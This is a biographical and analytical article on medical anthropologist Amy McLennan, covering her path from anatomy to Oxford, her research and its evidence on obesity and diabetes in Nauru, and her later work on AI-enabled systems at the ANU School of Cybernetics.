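# Amy McLennan: from health anthropology at Oxford to the ANU School of Cybernetics

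## Training and early career, to 2017

Amy McLennan is an Australian medical anthropologist and an associate professor at the Australian National University (ANU) School of Cybernetics. Medical anthropologists study how culture, social relations and history shape health and illness. They typically use ethnography, living among people for months, taking part in their daily life, and interviewing and observing them. Cybernetics is the study of how feedback steers systems of people, machines and environments. McLennan came to cybernetics late, after earning an anatomy degree, working in a state health department and in foreign aid, completing a doctorate at Oxford, and working in the Australian prime minister's department and at a design firm.

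Most of the public information about those years comes from McLennan herself. She described her career for Oxford's anthropology newsletter in *Alumnus Spotlight* (2018). At about the same time, she gave a similar account to the National Youth Science Forum, a program for school students that she had attended in 2000, and the forum published it as *Striving to improve human wellbeing*. The two texts share whole sentences, so neither independently confirms the other. She wrote both for fellow alumni, and neither gives the dates of her degrees. Separate records from Oxford, from the body that paid for her doctorate, and from a few other sources cover the dates and some of the facts.

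### Medical science, and the reasons for leaving it

After an exchange year in France, McLennan studied medical sciences at Flinders University in Adelaide, where she majored in nutrition, neuroscience, anatomy and physiology, according to her NYSF account. She also studied French, and the University of South Australia lists both medical sciences and French among her Flinders qualifications. She taught nurses and worked in a chemistry research laboratory. She then moved to the University of Adelaide for honours, which in Australia is an extra year of study built around a research project. Her project was in functional anatomy, which relates the structure of body parts to what they do. She received first-class honours, according to *The Guardian publishes St Cross Alumna's Article*, a news item from St Cross College, one of her Oxford colleges.

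Her honours supervisors were Rachel Norris and Maciej Henneberg. Henneberg was an anatomist who already worked partly in anthropology, which helps explain the advice he would give her. Oxford's Unit for Biocultural Variation and Obesity, a research group he later joined, lists him as Adelaide's professor of anthropological and comparative anatomy and head of a unit for biological anthropology.

At the end of her honours year, McLennan thought she had finished studying. She worked in the South Australian Department of Health and then in international development consulting, which involves planning and running aid projects for governments. She lists three consulting assignments: managing a preliminary human rights mission to Iraq, managing a visit to China about fiscal reform, and working on the team that designed Australia's aid program for Nauru, a small island republic in the Pacific where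 she later did her doctoral research. She doesn't name her employer or say what the team proposed. In *Bringing everyday life into the study of 'lifestyle diseases'* (2015), she mentions spending two months on Nauru in 2007, but doesn't say whether she went for the aid program or for the Oxford degree she began that year.

She writes that these jobs taught her that "science by itself often fails communities", though neither account gives an example. She reports that she came away with new questions, and that Henneberg told her she would not find the answers with the scientific method. He was presumably distinguishing questions that a laboratory can settle, such as what a diet does to blood sugar, from questions about why people eat as they do or why they ignore a health campaign. He suggested that she write to his colleague Stanley Ulijaszek, an anthropologist at Oxford.

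The 2015 article opens with an autobiographical note that gives an earlier, slightly different version of this story. Henneberg has the same role, noticing her curiosity about health questions that the scientific method handled badly and sending her to Ulijaszek. But McLennan also credits a second mentor, the late Adam Locket, who had studied at Oxford and thought its college life would suit her, and she does not mention the health department or the aid work. The versions are compatible, but in the note she traces her doubts to her own curiosity, while in the later accounts she traces them to what she saw at work. No one else has published a recollection that would settle how much each counted.

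Ulijaszek studies human nutrition both as a product of evolution and as something that varies between cultures. He sent McLennan his recent papers and research plans, and she spent what she calls "several years" revising applications with help from others. Those years must have overlapped with much of her other study and work, because the year in France, the Flinders degree, the honours year and both jobs all fell between 2000, when she was still at school, and 2007, when she arrived in Oxford.

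### Oxford: the MPhil, the doctorate and after

McLennan took the MPhil (Master of Philosophy) in medical anthropology, a two-year master's degree, at Oxford from 2007 to 2009. According to the University of Oxford's *MPhil in Medical Anthropology* (2025), second-year students now attend classes in critical reading and research methods and write a 30,000-word thesis with individual supervision, though the requirements in 2007 may have differed in detail. A Clarendon award, one of Oxford's graduate scholarships, and a bursary from St Cross College funded her studies. She told the NYSF that she had expected hard work but not that the course would "dismantle everything I thought I knew about the world".

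Unlike the 2018 profiles, which look back on this period, a Flinders University news item recorded her views while she was still a master's student working in Ulijaszek's obesity unit. She argued that most obesity policy assumed that individuals ate the wrong foods and exercised too little, and that it treated food as a source of energy. She said that, as anthropologists understood it, energy had "little to do with why we consume or buy food", and asked whether it was any wonder that policies based on these assumptions did not work.

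Her claim concerned people's motives for eating and did not dispute the physiology. Someone can gain weight by taking in more energy than they use and still have chosen the meal for the company, the price or household custom. A campaign that explains calories to that person gives correct information, but calories were not guiding the choice. This is the closest the early record comes to an example of science failing a community. In 2009, though, her claim was a hypothesis drawn from her reading and a short stay in Nauru, before her long fieldwork began.

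Flinders announced that McLennan had won a General Sir John Monash scholarship, which would let her extend her master's research into a doctorate. The General Sir John Monash Foundation gave eight of these awards that year, each worth up to $150,000 over three years, to Australians going on to postgraduate study at leading universities. The University of Queensland (2008), announcing another winner in the same round, called the award the Australian equivalent of a Rhodes or Fulbright scholarship. The comparison comes from a press office, but eight awards is a small number for a whole country. The ANU and the foundation, in *A/Prof Amy McLennan*, both date her award to 2009.

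She went straight on to a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, which usually involves three to four years of supervised research on one project and ends in a thesis (University of Oxford, *Introducing our courses*). She studied the rise of obesity in Nauru and the accompanying rise of non-communicable diseases (NCDs), which do not pass from person to person, such as type 2 diabetes and heart disease. She did ten months of fieldwork there in 2010 and 2011.

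A change in supervision affected the kind of study McLennan wrote. In the 2015 note she explains that she began under Ulijaszek alone, with "political ecological and biocultural approaches". Political ecologists study how power and trade determine what land and food people have; biocultural researchers study a population's biology and way of life together. Elisabeth Hsu later joined as co-supervisor and encouraged a "critical-interpretive and sociocultural perspective". Researchers in that tradition study what health and illness mean to the people concerned, and examine medical categories themselves. McLennan ended up questioning the terms "obesity" and "lifestyle" as well as looking for their causes, whereas a student with only the first kind of training might have taken the terms as settled.

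Oxford's repository provides an independent record of McLennan's DPhil thesis, *An ethnographic investigation of lifestyle change, living for the moment* (2013). It lists Ulijaszek and Hsu as supervisors and the Monash foundation as funder. The thesis was deposited with the university in February 2014.

The sources disagree about her colleges. A St Cross College item places her MPhil at St Edmund Hall and her DPhil at St Cross. In the acknowledgements to the 2015 article, McLennan instead thanks St Cross for support during the MPhil and St Edmund Hall for support during the DPhil. Her version is more likely, since the same St Cross item also describes her as a 2007 MPhil student.

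Alongside her research, McLennan taught medical anthropology and human sciences, organised academic conferences, and did consulting and facilitation work for companies in Britain and France, including programs for young offenders. She also represented Australia in drafting a youth response to the Sustainable Development Goals, which the United Nations was then preparing. In *Alumnus Spotlight*, she recalls concluding that anthropology could change lives for the better but "could do much more to have tangible influence".

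One item on that list can be checked, her statement that she facilitated a think tank to design a framework for EU-Pacific research on NCDs. Slides by Medina and Snowdon (2014), from a meeting in Auckland that December, place the event at a conference in Bremen in September 2014 and name two facilitators for its 32 delegates, McLennan of the University of Oxford and Gary Morgan of a firm called the MPT Innovation Group. The NYSF version of her profile accordingly uses the word "co-facilitated". The delegates concluded that one-size-fits-all programs were unlikely to succeed in the Pacific. They listed turning policy commitments into action and engaging local communities among the main difficulties, and both were close to the complaint that McLennan had made as a master's student.

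The Bremen meeting came after the thesis, and her job in this period is unclear. The General Sir John Monash Foundation credits her with postdoctoral training in medical anthropology at Oxford but gives no job title or dates. Publications show that she was working there in 2014. That August she and Ulijaszek published *Obesity emergence in the Pacific islands* (2014), a paper on Nauru and the Cook Islands. They started from the rise in body mass index (BMI), a rough measure of fatness calculated as weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Between 1980 and 2008, average BMI in the two countries rose more than four times as fast as the global average. Oxford issued a press release about the paper, on which McLennan was lead author, titled *Obesity in Pacific islands 'a colonial legacy'* (2014).

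### The prime minister's department and ThinkPlace

McLennan writes in *Alumnus Spotlight* that the period of "post-thesis consolidation" was not easy, though a press release and an international think tank within a month of each other look like the start of a steady academic career. She had never had her hopes up for so many opportunities "or experienced so many rejections". She does not name the posts or grants, and she credits a few friends and mentors with getting her through.

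McLennan moved from academia into government through a short internship at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet in Canberra, which advises the head of government and coordinates policy across departments. By her own account, the internship turned into more than two years of work and she left the department in 2017, so she must have joined by the end of 2015. She gives no starting date, but she was still appearing as an Oxford researcher in September 2014. NEXT Conference's *Amy McLennan*, a later speaker profile, gives her rank at the department as Senior Analyst.

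McLennan worked in the department's Project Office on gender violence, innovation, cyber security, health, cities and migration. No single department was responsible for these problems. She was surprised by "how consistently 'culture' came up as a 'problem' in all of these", and by how poorly the teams then dealt with it.

She does not elaborate, and her remark could be read in more than one way. In work on gender violence, "culture" might mean attitudes to women; in cyber security, the habits of an office; in migration, the customs of newcomers. In each case, a team that blames a difficulty on culture has a label for whatever its plan failed to allow for, and may feel no need to find out what people are doing and why, which is where an anthropologist's work begins. McLennan had encountered the same habit in her own field, where health experts blamed the failure of Pacific obesity programs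 on "traditional" ideas about body size, an explanation that she and her colleagues disputed in a 2018 paper.

The remark is weak evidence about Australian government, because it is one person's recollection, she quotes no document, and someone with her training would be quick to notice the word. It is better evidence about McLennan herself, since it fits both what she had argued as a student and where she went next.

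She kept publishing while in the department. Her publication list in ARDC's *ORCID Profile* includes an April 2016 article on British obesity policy between 1997 and 2015. In it, she and her co-author described how the government-commissioned Foresight report of 2007 presented obesity as a complex problem that called for action well beyond personal responsibility. Yet the programs that followed, such as the Change4Life marketing campaign, went back to urging individuals to change their habits, and after 2011 ministers added voluntary commitments by companies. The two concluded that policy reflected the advisers, political pressures and values of the day at least as much as the evidence. A second article from the same month draws on her earlier training in anatomy, which she had left as a career. It compares the Chinese names of acupuncture points with the structures found beneath them in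 dissection, and argues that the names came from the study of corpses.

At the department, McLennan also met people who impressed her with how they handled culture and society in policy design, and in 2017 she moved to the consultancy ThinkPlace Global. Policy Forum's author note, *Amy McLennan*, describes the work as human-centred design. Such designers start with how a service's users live, and test early versions with them before anyone commits to a plan. McLennan developed ways of running group workshops there, and says she learned to turn social research into action faster. She had criticised anthropology for its lack of influence, and the purpose of design work was to produce something usable. She names no client or project from her time at the firm, so the results of that work cannot be judged.

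Her stay was short. In late 2017 a fellow Monash scholar introduced her to Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who had recently returned to Australia to set up a new institute at the ANU. McLennan joined the institute in April 2018.

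## Research on obesity in Nauru

Nauru is a coral island of 21 square kilometres with about 10,000 people. For most of the twentieth century its economy depended on phosphate, a mineral used in fertiliser. Germany ruled the island until the First World War. Australia then ran it on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. According to McLennan and Ulijaszek, the three governments bought the phosphate at cost price. Nauru became independent in 1968, took over the mines in 1970, and for a time was one of the world's richest countries per person. Its economy collapsed in the early 2000s.

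During this history, Nauruans became heavier and many developed diabetes. In her 2015 article, McLennan cites a rise in recorded diabetes from 2% of the population to over 30% within fifteen years in the 1960s and 1970s. Mean BMI in Nauru rose by more than 2.0 units a decade from 1980 to 2008, compared with 0.4 for men and 0.5 for women worldwide. For someone 1.65 metres tall, the Nauruan rate would mean gaining about 15 kilograms over those 28 years, compared with 3 to 4 kilograms at the global rate.

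*National, regional, and global trends in adult overweight and obesity prevalences* explains that the BMI trends are estimates from a statistical model fitted to scattered health surveys. Khambalia, Phongsavan and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence and risk factors of diabetes and impaired fasting glucose in Nauru*, note that the 1975 survey found two undiagnosed diabetics for every known one. If the early 2% diabetes figure counted only diagnosed cases, the full rate at that ratio would have been about 6%, so better detection explains part of the later rise, though probably not most of it.

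The rises in diabetes and weight also happened in different periods. Recorded diabetes had peaked by 1975 and was level or falling during the years covered by the BMI estimates. An explanation of the weight gain therefore does not necessarily explain the diabetes, although McLennan's work covers both.

### The fieldwork

The 2014 paper lists McLennan's doctoral fieldwork as eleven months rather than ten, from February to May 2010 and from August 2010 to February 2011. Counting part months as whole ones would explain the difference.

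McLennan spent time in people's homes, the hospital, the dialysis unit, the foot clinic and school nutrition classes. She recorded over fifty life histories, in interviews of two to six hours with Nauruans aged 20 to 83, and searched archives in Australia, Nauru and Britain. She had planned to trace how diet and physical activity changed over the twentieth century. In a 2024 article for *The Guardian*, she recalled that islanders did not regard these as the biggest changes they had lived through. They talked about lost land, money, mining and weakening family ties, and she redirected the research towards those subjects.

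### The argument about "lifestyle"

Health researchers often call obesity and type 2 diabetes "lifestyle diseases". In 2015 McLennan asked what they meant by "lifestyle". For the sociologist Max Weber, a style of life belonged to a social group and combined income, occupation, education and status. When health researchers adopted the term in the early 1970s, they mostly used it for individuals' habits, such as smoking or exercise, which they could measure separately.

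McLennan found three uses of the word "lifestyle" in research on Nauru. In some studies, researchers assumed that lifestyle had changed without observing it. The scientist Jared Diamond, for example, proposed in 2003 that wealth had allowed Nauruans to stop working and become sedentary. McLennan objects that he cited no evidence. Few Nauruans had held jobs under colonial rule, whereas most people she met wanted paid work, and some had left school to get it. Mining income went to landowners, who were generally older and shared less of it over time, so younger people looked for their own income.

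Other researchers treated island life as fixed and explained obesity by inherited biology. Most reduced lifestyle to what they could convert into calories, mainly eating and exercise. McLennan bases her objection to this approach on a story from Ruby Thoma, the Nauruan nurse who set up the island's public health department in the 1990s. The department asked people to keep diaries of their daily activities. One woman wrote that she had visited one person, then another, and the day was over. People asked Thoma where they were supposed to fit anything else. The survey's organisers discarded these answers as "confounding data", and later campaigns discouraged sitting and chatting as sedentary behaviour.

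McLennan also draws evidence from the Nauruan language. Nauruans commonly translate "healthy" as *omo tsimorum*, roughly "good life", and a person can feel this way because relations with family and friends are going well. Its opposite, *baka tsimorum*, can come from an ear infection or an argument at home. *Pweda*, a verb meaning "to swell", describes a satisfying fullness that may follow a large plate of rice, a shared meal, sex or pregnancy. Schoolchildren who made posters for World Diabetes Day in 2011 listed nagging and being left alone by one's mother as unhealthy, along with sweets and cigarettes.

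This is good evidence about why advice to eat less and exercise more might not persuade people, but weaker evidence about why Nauruans gained weight. They presumably also valued company and a full stomach when they were slim, so something in their circumstances had to change. McLennan reports that some Nauruans still expected people to give food away, while others thought everyone should pay or work for a fair share, and that the resulting friction pushed people towards eating alone from individual packets. She concedes that how such changes might lead to obesity "is not well understood".

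### Isolation and genes

In their 2014 paper, McLennan and Ulijaszek weighed three explanations for the rise in obesity in Nauru and the Cook Islands, including the thrifty genotype hypothesis, which the geneticist James Neel proposed in 1962. On this view, famine favoured people whose bodies stored energy efficiently, and their descendants put on weight when food became plentiful. Later researchers, including Paul Zimmet, the Australian diabetologist behind the Nauru surveys of the 1970s, applied the idea to islanders, whose ancestors had endured long voyages and periodic hunger on isolated islands.

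The two anthropologists replied that islanders were not so isolated. Nauru had a tribe, Iruwa, for the children of foreign mothers. They added that survival did not depend only on body fat, since Nauruans cooked and dried pandanus fruit into foods that kept for up to six years. They also argued that genes change too slowly to explain a rise within decades.

The last objection is weaker than they suggest. Neel's hypothesis is that old genes met a new food supply, so it does not require genes to have changed in the twentieth century. It was meant to explain why some populations would respond more strongly than others, not when obesity arrived. The points about trade and food storage are stronger, because they cast doubt on the famines that supposedly selected the genes.

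In 2024 McLennan went further and wrote that no archaeological, anthropological or genetic data supported the idea that islanders were specially predisposed. By then researchers had identified a serious candidate gene, CREBRF. Nearly half of Samoans carry a variant of it that raises the risk of obesity by up to 35% when combined with poor diet and inactivity, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Newly Identified 'Thrifty' Genetic Variant May Explain Samoan Obesity* (2016). Stephen McGarvey, one of the researchers, warned in Medical Xpress' *Newly found, 'thrifty' genetic variant influences Samoan obesity* (2016) that this did not mean Samoans were "fated to be obese".

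Evidence that natural selection favoured the variant has since grown. Miwa, Isshiki and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic and single-locus selection on BMI during Polynesian expansion*, sequenced the genomes of 22 Tongan men and found unusually long stretches of identical DNA around the variant, which form when selection spreads a gene quickly. The signal was among the strongest on the chromosome. They estimated that the variant began to spread about 2,800 years ago, around the time people first settled Tonga. The sample is small, and they mention that the variant may have helped people by adding muscle or keeping them warm at sea, since other studies link it to lean mass more than to fat.

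So McLennan's sentence was too strong for the Pacific as a whole, but it is better supported for Nauru. Nauruans are mainly Micronesian, and *Limited Metabolic Effect of the CREBRFR457Q Obesity Variant in Mice* notes that the variant is common in Polynesians but scarce in Micronesians. Yet Nauru had the highest mean BMI in the world in 2008, according to *Health Challenges of the Pacific Region*. Moreover, carriers of the variant are more likely to be obese but less likely to have diabetes, a paradox that *Exploring the Paradoxical Relationship of a Creb 3 Regulatory Factor Missense Variant* sets out to study. The best-known thrifty variant therefore cannot explain much of the Nauruan diabetes epidemic, though other genes might contribute.

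Diabetes rates in Nauru itself also provide an indirect argument for the role of genes. Khambalia and colleagues describe a 1991 analysis in which the age-adjusted rate among adults fell from 27.9% in 1975–76 to 24.0% in 1987. Obesity, smoking and physical activity had not changed, so the researchers proposed that genetically susceptible people had died earlier and had fewer children. Critics thought the fall was too fast for this explanation and pointed to better nutrition before birth and in infancy after the war. The margins of error around the two percentages overlap, so the fall is weak evidence for either theory.

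### Small islands and imported food

Another explanation is that a small island cannot grow enough food for a rising population and its government has little power in trade negotiations, so people come to depend on cheap, energy-dense imports. McLennan and Ulijaszek accept much of this but argue that colonial authorities made the shortage worse. Mining stripped the interior, where Nauruans had harvested pandanus, and shipping and industry damaged the reef. From the 1920s the administration encouraged larger families under the slogan "populate or perish". Missionaries taught islanders that their food habits were wrong. One missionary's wife proudly described persuading Nauruans to fry fish, which they had eaten raw.

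In the usual account of obesity in Nauru, people shifted to imported, high-calorie food in the 1960s and 1970s. In *The problem with relying on dietary surveys*, McLennan, Shimanovich, Ulijaszek and colleagues (2018) re-examined the three surveys on which that account is largely based and compared them with import records, archives and ethnography. George Bray, the colonial medical officer, did the first for a medical thesis. Nancy Kirk, a government nutritionist, spent four weeks on the island for the second. Helen Ringrose and Zimmet did the third, asking people at a clinic what they had eaten over the previous day and week.

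| Survey | People surveyed | Reported calories per person per day | Re-estimate in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bray, 1927 | Not stated | 3,464 | 5,500–6,500 |
| Kirk, 1957 | 181 | 2,900 | About 6,000 |
| Ringrose and Zimmet, 1979 | 77 | 6,092 | None |

Intake roughly doubled after 1957 on the published figures, but hardly changed on the revised ones. The revised figure for 1927 adds sugar, which Bray estimated at 500 to 750 grams a day but left out of his total. The suggested revision for 1957 doubles Kirk's estimate, because she put her households' intake at 1.66 pounds of food per person a day when the island's prisoners received about 3.1 pounds.

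Both corrections are uncertain. Bray wrote that people used sugar partly as a substitute for the other foods on his list, so adding all of it to the full total counts some food twice. Kirk's shortfall is measured in weight, but a pound of fish and a pound of sugar contain very different amounts of energy. An average of 6,000 calories a day is also about twice what adults were thought to need, and it is hard to reconcile with the slim Nauruans in photographs from before 1960. The evidence supports the paper's statement that it is unclear whether intake rose, but it is much weaker support for calling intake "fairly consistent" over the century.

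Their evidence on the *kind* of food is stronger. Customs records from the early 1920s list over 60 types of imported food. Bray was already complaining about sugar and tinned meat, and he recommended banning the sale of sugar and importing only brown rice. Fifty years later, Ringrose and Zimmet found a diet high in fat, low in fibre and largely imported, but they recommended nutrition teaching and local food production rather than import controls. An imported diet alone therefore cannot explain why diabetes rose when it did, but larger quantities of the same foods could still explain it, once Nauruans had mining money to spend.

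The paper also gives a reason to distrust the surveys. Nauruans told McLennan that they had learned which answers would please health researchers and get rid of them quickly, and some gleefully recalled the stories they had made up. Her own interviews could have the same problem. Living on the island for most of a year gave her more chances to notice false answers, but no one else has checked her interviews against a second source.

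Physical activity has had less attention in this debate. The 2004 national survey, which Khambalia and colleagues analysed using 1,592 people with complete data, found no link between diabetes and any of its measures of diet or exercise. This seems to support McLennan, but Khambalia and colleagues give good reasons for caution. The survey asked about no foods except fruit and vegetables, and only 1.2% of Nauruans were active enough to meet a standard threshold for health benefits. When almost everyone is inactive, inactivity cannot explain why some Nauruans have diabetes and others do not, but it may still help explain why Nauru has more diabetes than other countries. Larger waists and higher cholesterol were associated with diabetes, which fits the conventional account.

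### Social change under colonial rule

McLennan and Ulijaszek prefer the explanation that colonial schools, churches and the cash economy changed how islanders treated one another, which in turn changed their eating habits. The anthropologist Camilla Wedgwood, who worked on Nauru in 1935, saw adults teaching children to give things away and shaming them for meanness. In the Cook Islands in the 1970s, two other anthropologists had pupils play a game in which they could cooperate or compete for money. Schooling strongly and consistently influenced rivalry, while family background had only a weak influence.

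McLennan's most concrete case from Nauru is a failed kitchen garden. A woman grew vegetables near her house, on land she owned jointly with relatives. When the crop was ready, the relatives claimed a share as co-owners, and some sold what they took. The woman, who had done all the work, gave up gardening, and her household went back to buying imported food.

The case shows how a dispute over sharing can change a household's diet even when nobody's views on nutrition change. A campaign to hand out seeds would not have addressed the problem. The paper does not establish whether money, conflicting values or something else caused the quarrel. Relatives presumably also quarrel over shared land in places without an obesity epidemic.

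The paper concludes that colonial processes "may have" created the conditions for obesity, and that no factor causes it alone. The University of Oxford made a stronger claim in its press release, saying that social changes under colonial rule had "significantly contributed" to unhealthy diets. In the release, McLennan was hopeful that habits which had changed quickly once could do so again if programs addressed whole communities and not only people labelled obese.

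### Health campaigns as part of the problem

Pacific islanders have lived with obesity programs longer than anyone else. Colonial authorities opened a weight-loss clinic on Nauru in 1963, although locals later said it lasted about a month and involved no more than ten people. In *Body size, body norms and some unintended consequences of obesity intervention*, Hardin, McLennan and Brewis (2018) used fieldwork from two countries to test whether a traditional preference for large bodies explains why such programs fail. Jessica Hardin spent 16 months in Samoa, where she interviewed community members, diabetes patients and health workers. She and McLennan coded their notes and transcripts separately, then compared the themes with Alexandra Brewis, an anthropologist who studies fat stigma.

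They found no single preference for body size. On Nauru, calling someone skinny could be a worse insult than calling them fat, because it implied that their family did not look after them. But teenage boys wanted to be lean and quick for fights, and many women had tried one diet after another. One woman joked that she wanted diabetes because it would make her thin. In Samoa, some married women avoided exercising in public because neighbours might think they were looking for a lover.

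From this the paper concluded that obesity programs fail because they reshape ideas about the body in confusing ways, not because they conflict with old ones. Among other things, it recommended that programs aim at better nutrition and stop concentrating on body size. The interviews refute the claim that islanders all admire fatness, but they do not show that the campaigns caused the new attitudes, which could also have come from television, the internet or travel. Nor do they show that the confusion made anyone heavier. The paper introduces the idea as a hypothesis, and the study did not compare Nauru with a similar island that had no campaigns.

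In her 2024 *Guardian* article, McLennan criticised fifty years of diabetes policy on similar grounds. She wrote that the first survey team had made assumptions about genes, modern diets and inactivity, and had believed that Nauru was isolated until the Second World War. Governments had been funding diet and exercise education ever since, with little improvement. She proposed that researchers look at chronic stress, poverty, polluted air and gut microbes, all of which other studies have linked to diabetes. In *Challenging What We Know About Diabetes* (2024), her employer, the ANU School of Cybernetics, presented the article as an example of cybernetic thinking.

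The criticism that little has improved is only partly fair. Recorded diabetes fell from 34.4% in 1975 to 22.0% of people aged 25 and over in 2004. However, the 1975 team tested people in only two of the island's fourteen districts and measured blood sugar two hours after a dose of glucose. The 2004 team used a fasting test, which misses more cases among Micronesians. Some of the fall is therefore probably due to these differences in method, and Khambalia and colleagues still judged diabetes a major problem. No one has shown that health education caused the rest of the fall.

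The fall in diabetes is also hard to explain by the causes McLennan proposes. Poverty and insecurity grew as the phosphate money ran out, so if they were driving the epidemic, diabetes should have risen. A long delay between hardship and illness could explain the mismatch, but the article has no measurements of stress or air quality on Nauru to compare with the diabetes figures. McLennan does not claim to have replaced the old theory, and writes that her questions do "not necessarily preclude" diet or physical activity as contributing factors.

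### Whether two islands can show a cause

Nauru and the Cook Islands had the fastest BMI increases in the world, and McLennan and Ulijaszek had each already studied one of them. Two cases with the same extreme outcome can suggest a cause, but these islands have much in common besides colonial rule, including small populations, imported food and Pacific ancestry. It would be more useful to compare them with colonised islands where BMI rose later or more slowly.

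Colonial rule alone cannot explain why diabetes rose faster in Nauru than in Samoa. Samoa was a colony until 1962, yet in 1978 only 1.2% of men and 2.2% of women there had diabetes, when Nauru was already famous for the disease. By 2013 the figure in Samoa was close to 20% for both sexes, according to *Associations between fasting glucose rate-of-change and the missense variant, rs373863828*. Samoa took 35 years to reach a level that Nauru had passed in 15.

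The 2014 paper does not compare Nauru with Samoa, but its suggestion that social change may spread faster in small, closely connected populations is a partial reply. Samoa has nearly 200,000 people and Nauru about 10,000. Nauru also lost most of its land to mining and then became suddenly rich, while most Samoans still live outside the urban area. These differences fit McLennan's history of the island well, but they fit the conventional account equally well because sudden wealth also buys food, cars and leisure.

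Diabetes rates on other islands have since caught up with Nauru's. Surveys found diabetes in 32.1% of adults on Pohnpei, in Micronesia, in 2002, and in 28.1% of adults in Kiribati in 2006, though the Kiribati team used a lower threshold. Nauru now looks more like an early case of a regional epidemic than an exception, so its particular history may explain why the epidemic started early there better than it explains the epidemic itself.

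A program that rebuilt shared gardens, meals and food stores in some districts could test the social explanation more directly. If a loss of sharing and trust contributed to obesity, health should improve more in those districts than in others given standard diet advice. McLennan and Ulijaszek recommended working through existing social ties in this way, but the evidence they cited was a review linking social relationships to lower mortality, and they reported no trial on either island.

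## Work on AI-enabled systems at the ANU, from 2018

McLennan was still publishing on Nauru when she became a research fellow at Genevieve Bell's new 3A Institute in April 2018. Bell had spent much of her career at the chipmaker Intel, studying how people used technology, and the ANU recruited her in 2017 under a ten-year plan to expand engineering and computer science. In *Alumnus Spotlight*, McLennan wrote that the institute's work mattered to her because "the future is already being built all around us" but very few people had a part in designing it.

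### The 3A Institute and the School of Cybernetics

The three As are autonomy, agency and assurance. Technology Decisions' *Institute part of ANU's 10-year tech plan* reports that Bell founded the institute with Data61, the data research arm of Australia's national science agency. Its staff studied cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines that sense and act on their surroundings. ANU wanted them to create a new applied science with its own questions, teaching programs and certified practitioners.

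The three As, as the ANU School of Cybernetics describes them, are autonomy, agency and assurance. For a driverless mining truck, autonomy concerns whether it should drive itself at all, even if it can. Agency concerns how much it may decide without a person, whether it may change its behaviour as it learns, and who can override it. Assurance covers safety, law and public trust, including who pays if the truck hits someone. The staff later added interfaces (how people know they are dealing with AI), indicators (what to measure besides productivity) and intent (whom the system serves). All six themes consist of questions without standard answers, as does McLennan's own writing on AI.

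KPMG, Macquarie Group and Microsoft began backing the institute in 2018, the year it launched a pilot curriculum, according to iTnews' *Microsoft, Macquarie Group and KPMG throw weight behind AI institute*. The ANU School of Cybernetics discloses that Microsoft, Meta, the Commonwealth Bank and the Department of Defence have each given more than $10,000 since 2021. Such donors build or use the kinds of systems that staff teach students to question. They can offer practical problems to work on, but their funding also gives staff a reason to be tactful.

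In 2021 the institute became the School of Cybernetics, one of three schools in the university's engineering and computer science college. Bell directed it until 2023 and became the university's vice-chancellor in 2024, according to ANU.

"Cybernetics" comes from the Greek word for a ship's helmsman. The French physicist André-Marie Ampère used it in the 1830s for the science of civil government. In the 1940s the American mathematician Norbert Wiener applied it to control and communication in animals and machines. The basic mechanism of cybernetics is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. Wiener's circle, which included the anthropologist Margaret Mead, looked for similar feedback loops in living bodies and societies.

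Bell told Gibb, in an interview for the advisory firm Brunswick, that "something got lost" when researchers turned from cybernetics to artificial intelligence. They had been studying relations between people and machines, and now they were trying to make a machine simulate the brain. McLennan returns to the wider view with her term "AI-enabled system", which means an arrangement of people, technology and environment in which AI is one part. In a supermarket, for example, what shoppers buy changes what the software orders, which changes what they can buy next.

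### Her posts and teaching

McLennan's early work at the institute included a good deal of teaching. NEXT Conference describes her, then a research fellow, as one of the people who designed and delivered the institute's courses and masterclasses. The institute also piloted a Master of Applied Cybernetics, which the School still offers. Andrew Meares, a former newspaper photographer who joined the institute in 2019 and later gave public talks with McLennan, convened one of its courses, "Framing questions about cyber-physical systems". McLennan's share of the curriculum is hard to separate from that of her colleagues.

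She was also a Tuckwell Fellow in those years, one of the academics who mentor undergraduates on the ANU's Tuckwell scholarships. According to the General Sir John Monash Foundation, she is a Senior Fellow of the Higher Education Academy, a professional recognition for university teachers.

McLennan was a senior fellow at the ANU in June 2022, according to the conference entry *Roundtable participant* (McLennan, 2022). By 2025 she was an associate professor. In the School's list of research supervisors, she compares her approach to that of the anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson, Margaret Mead's daughter.

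### Data as a partial record

McLennan co-wrote *Do more data equal more truth?* (2021) with Bell, Maia Gould, Brenda Martin and Ellen O'Brien. It appeared in an Australian social policy journal's special issue on big data, the very large collections of records that governments and companies now hold. They argued that data are "only ever a partial snapshot" of people, communities and places, and that anyone who wants to change something with such data must first know the wider context. Without it, an analyst may ask the wrong questions, collect the wrong records or misread the results.

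They recommended "de-centring" data, which means studying the whole system in which people collect, store and use data, of which the dataset is one part. Suppose a health department finds that fewer people from one district are coming to hospital with diabetes. The district may have become healthier, or the bus to the hospital may have stopped running. More admissions records would not show which explanation was right, but a few conversations with residents might. McLennan had heard of a similar failure in Nauru, where survey organisers discarded the diaries of people who spent their days visiting.

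Few statisticians would deny that data are partial, but the recommendation that practitioners should prefer "deeper understanding, not simply more truth" is more disputable. In the hospital example, what residents say about the bus is also data, and it helps only if it is true. The recommendation also gives a department no way to judge when partial data are good enough, and no department can study a whole system before every decision. The ANU's record of *Do more data equal more truth?* shows a modest six citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. The authors are listed alphabetically, so the order of their names does not show how much McLennan contributed.

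### The toaster called Brad

McLennan applied this approach to a single machine in the essay *What can cybernetics and a toaster teach us about cyber security*, which began as a talk at the June 2022 conference. She had worked on cyber security in government, and she wanted security professionals to look beyond hackers and software.

Brad is an internet-connected toaster whose programmed goal is to make toast. If nobody uses it, a motor waggles its lever. If that fails, it orders bread from a supermarket. As a last resort, it finds another user online and books a courier to deliver it to them.

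Brad's designer, Simone Rebaudengo, built five working toasters and lent them to homes, offices and studios around London, as he explains in *Addicted Products* (2014), an IxDA award entry. McLennan, however, presents Brad as a concept from the near future. She also names Rebaudengo's partner as "The Hague Design Research Centre", whereas he credits Haque Design Research and the Dutch university TU Delft.

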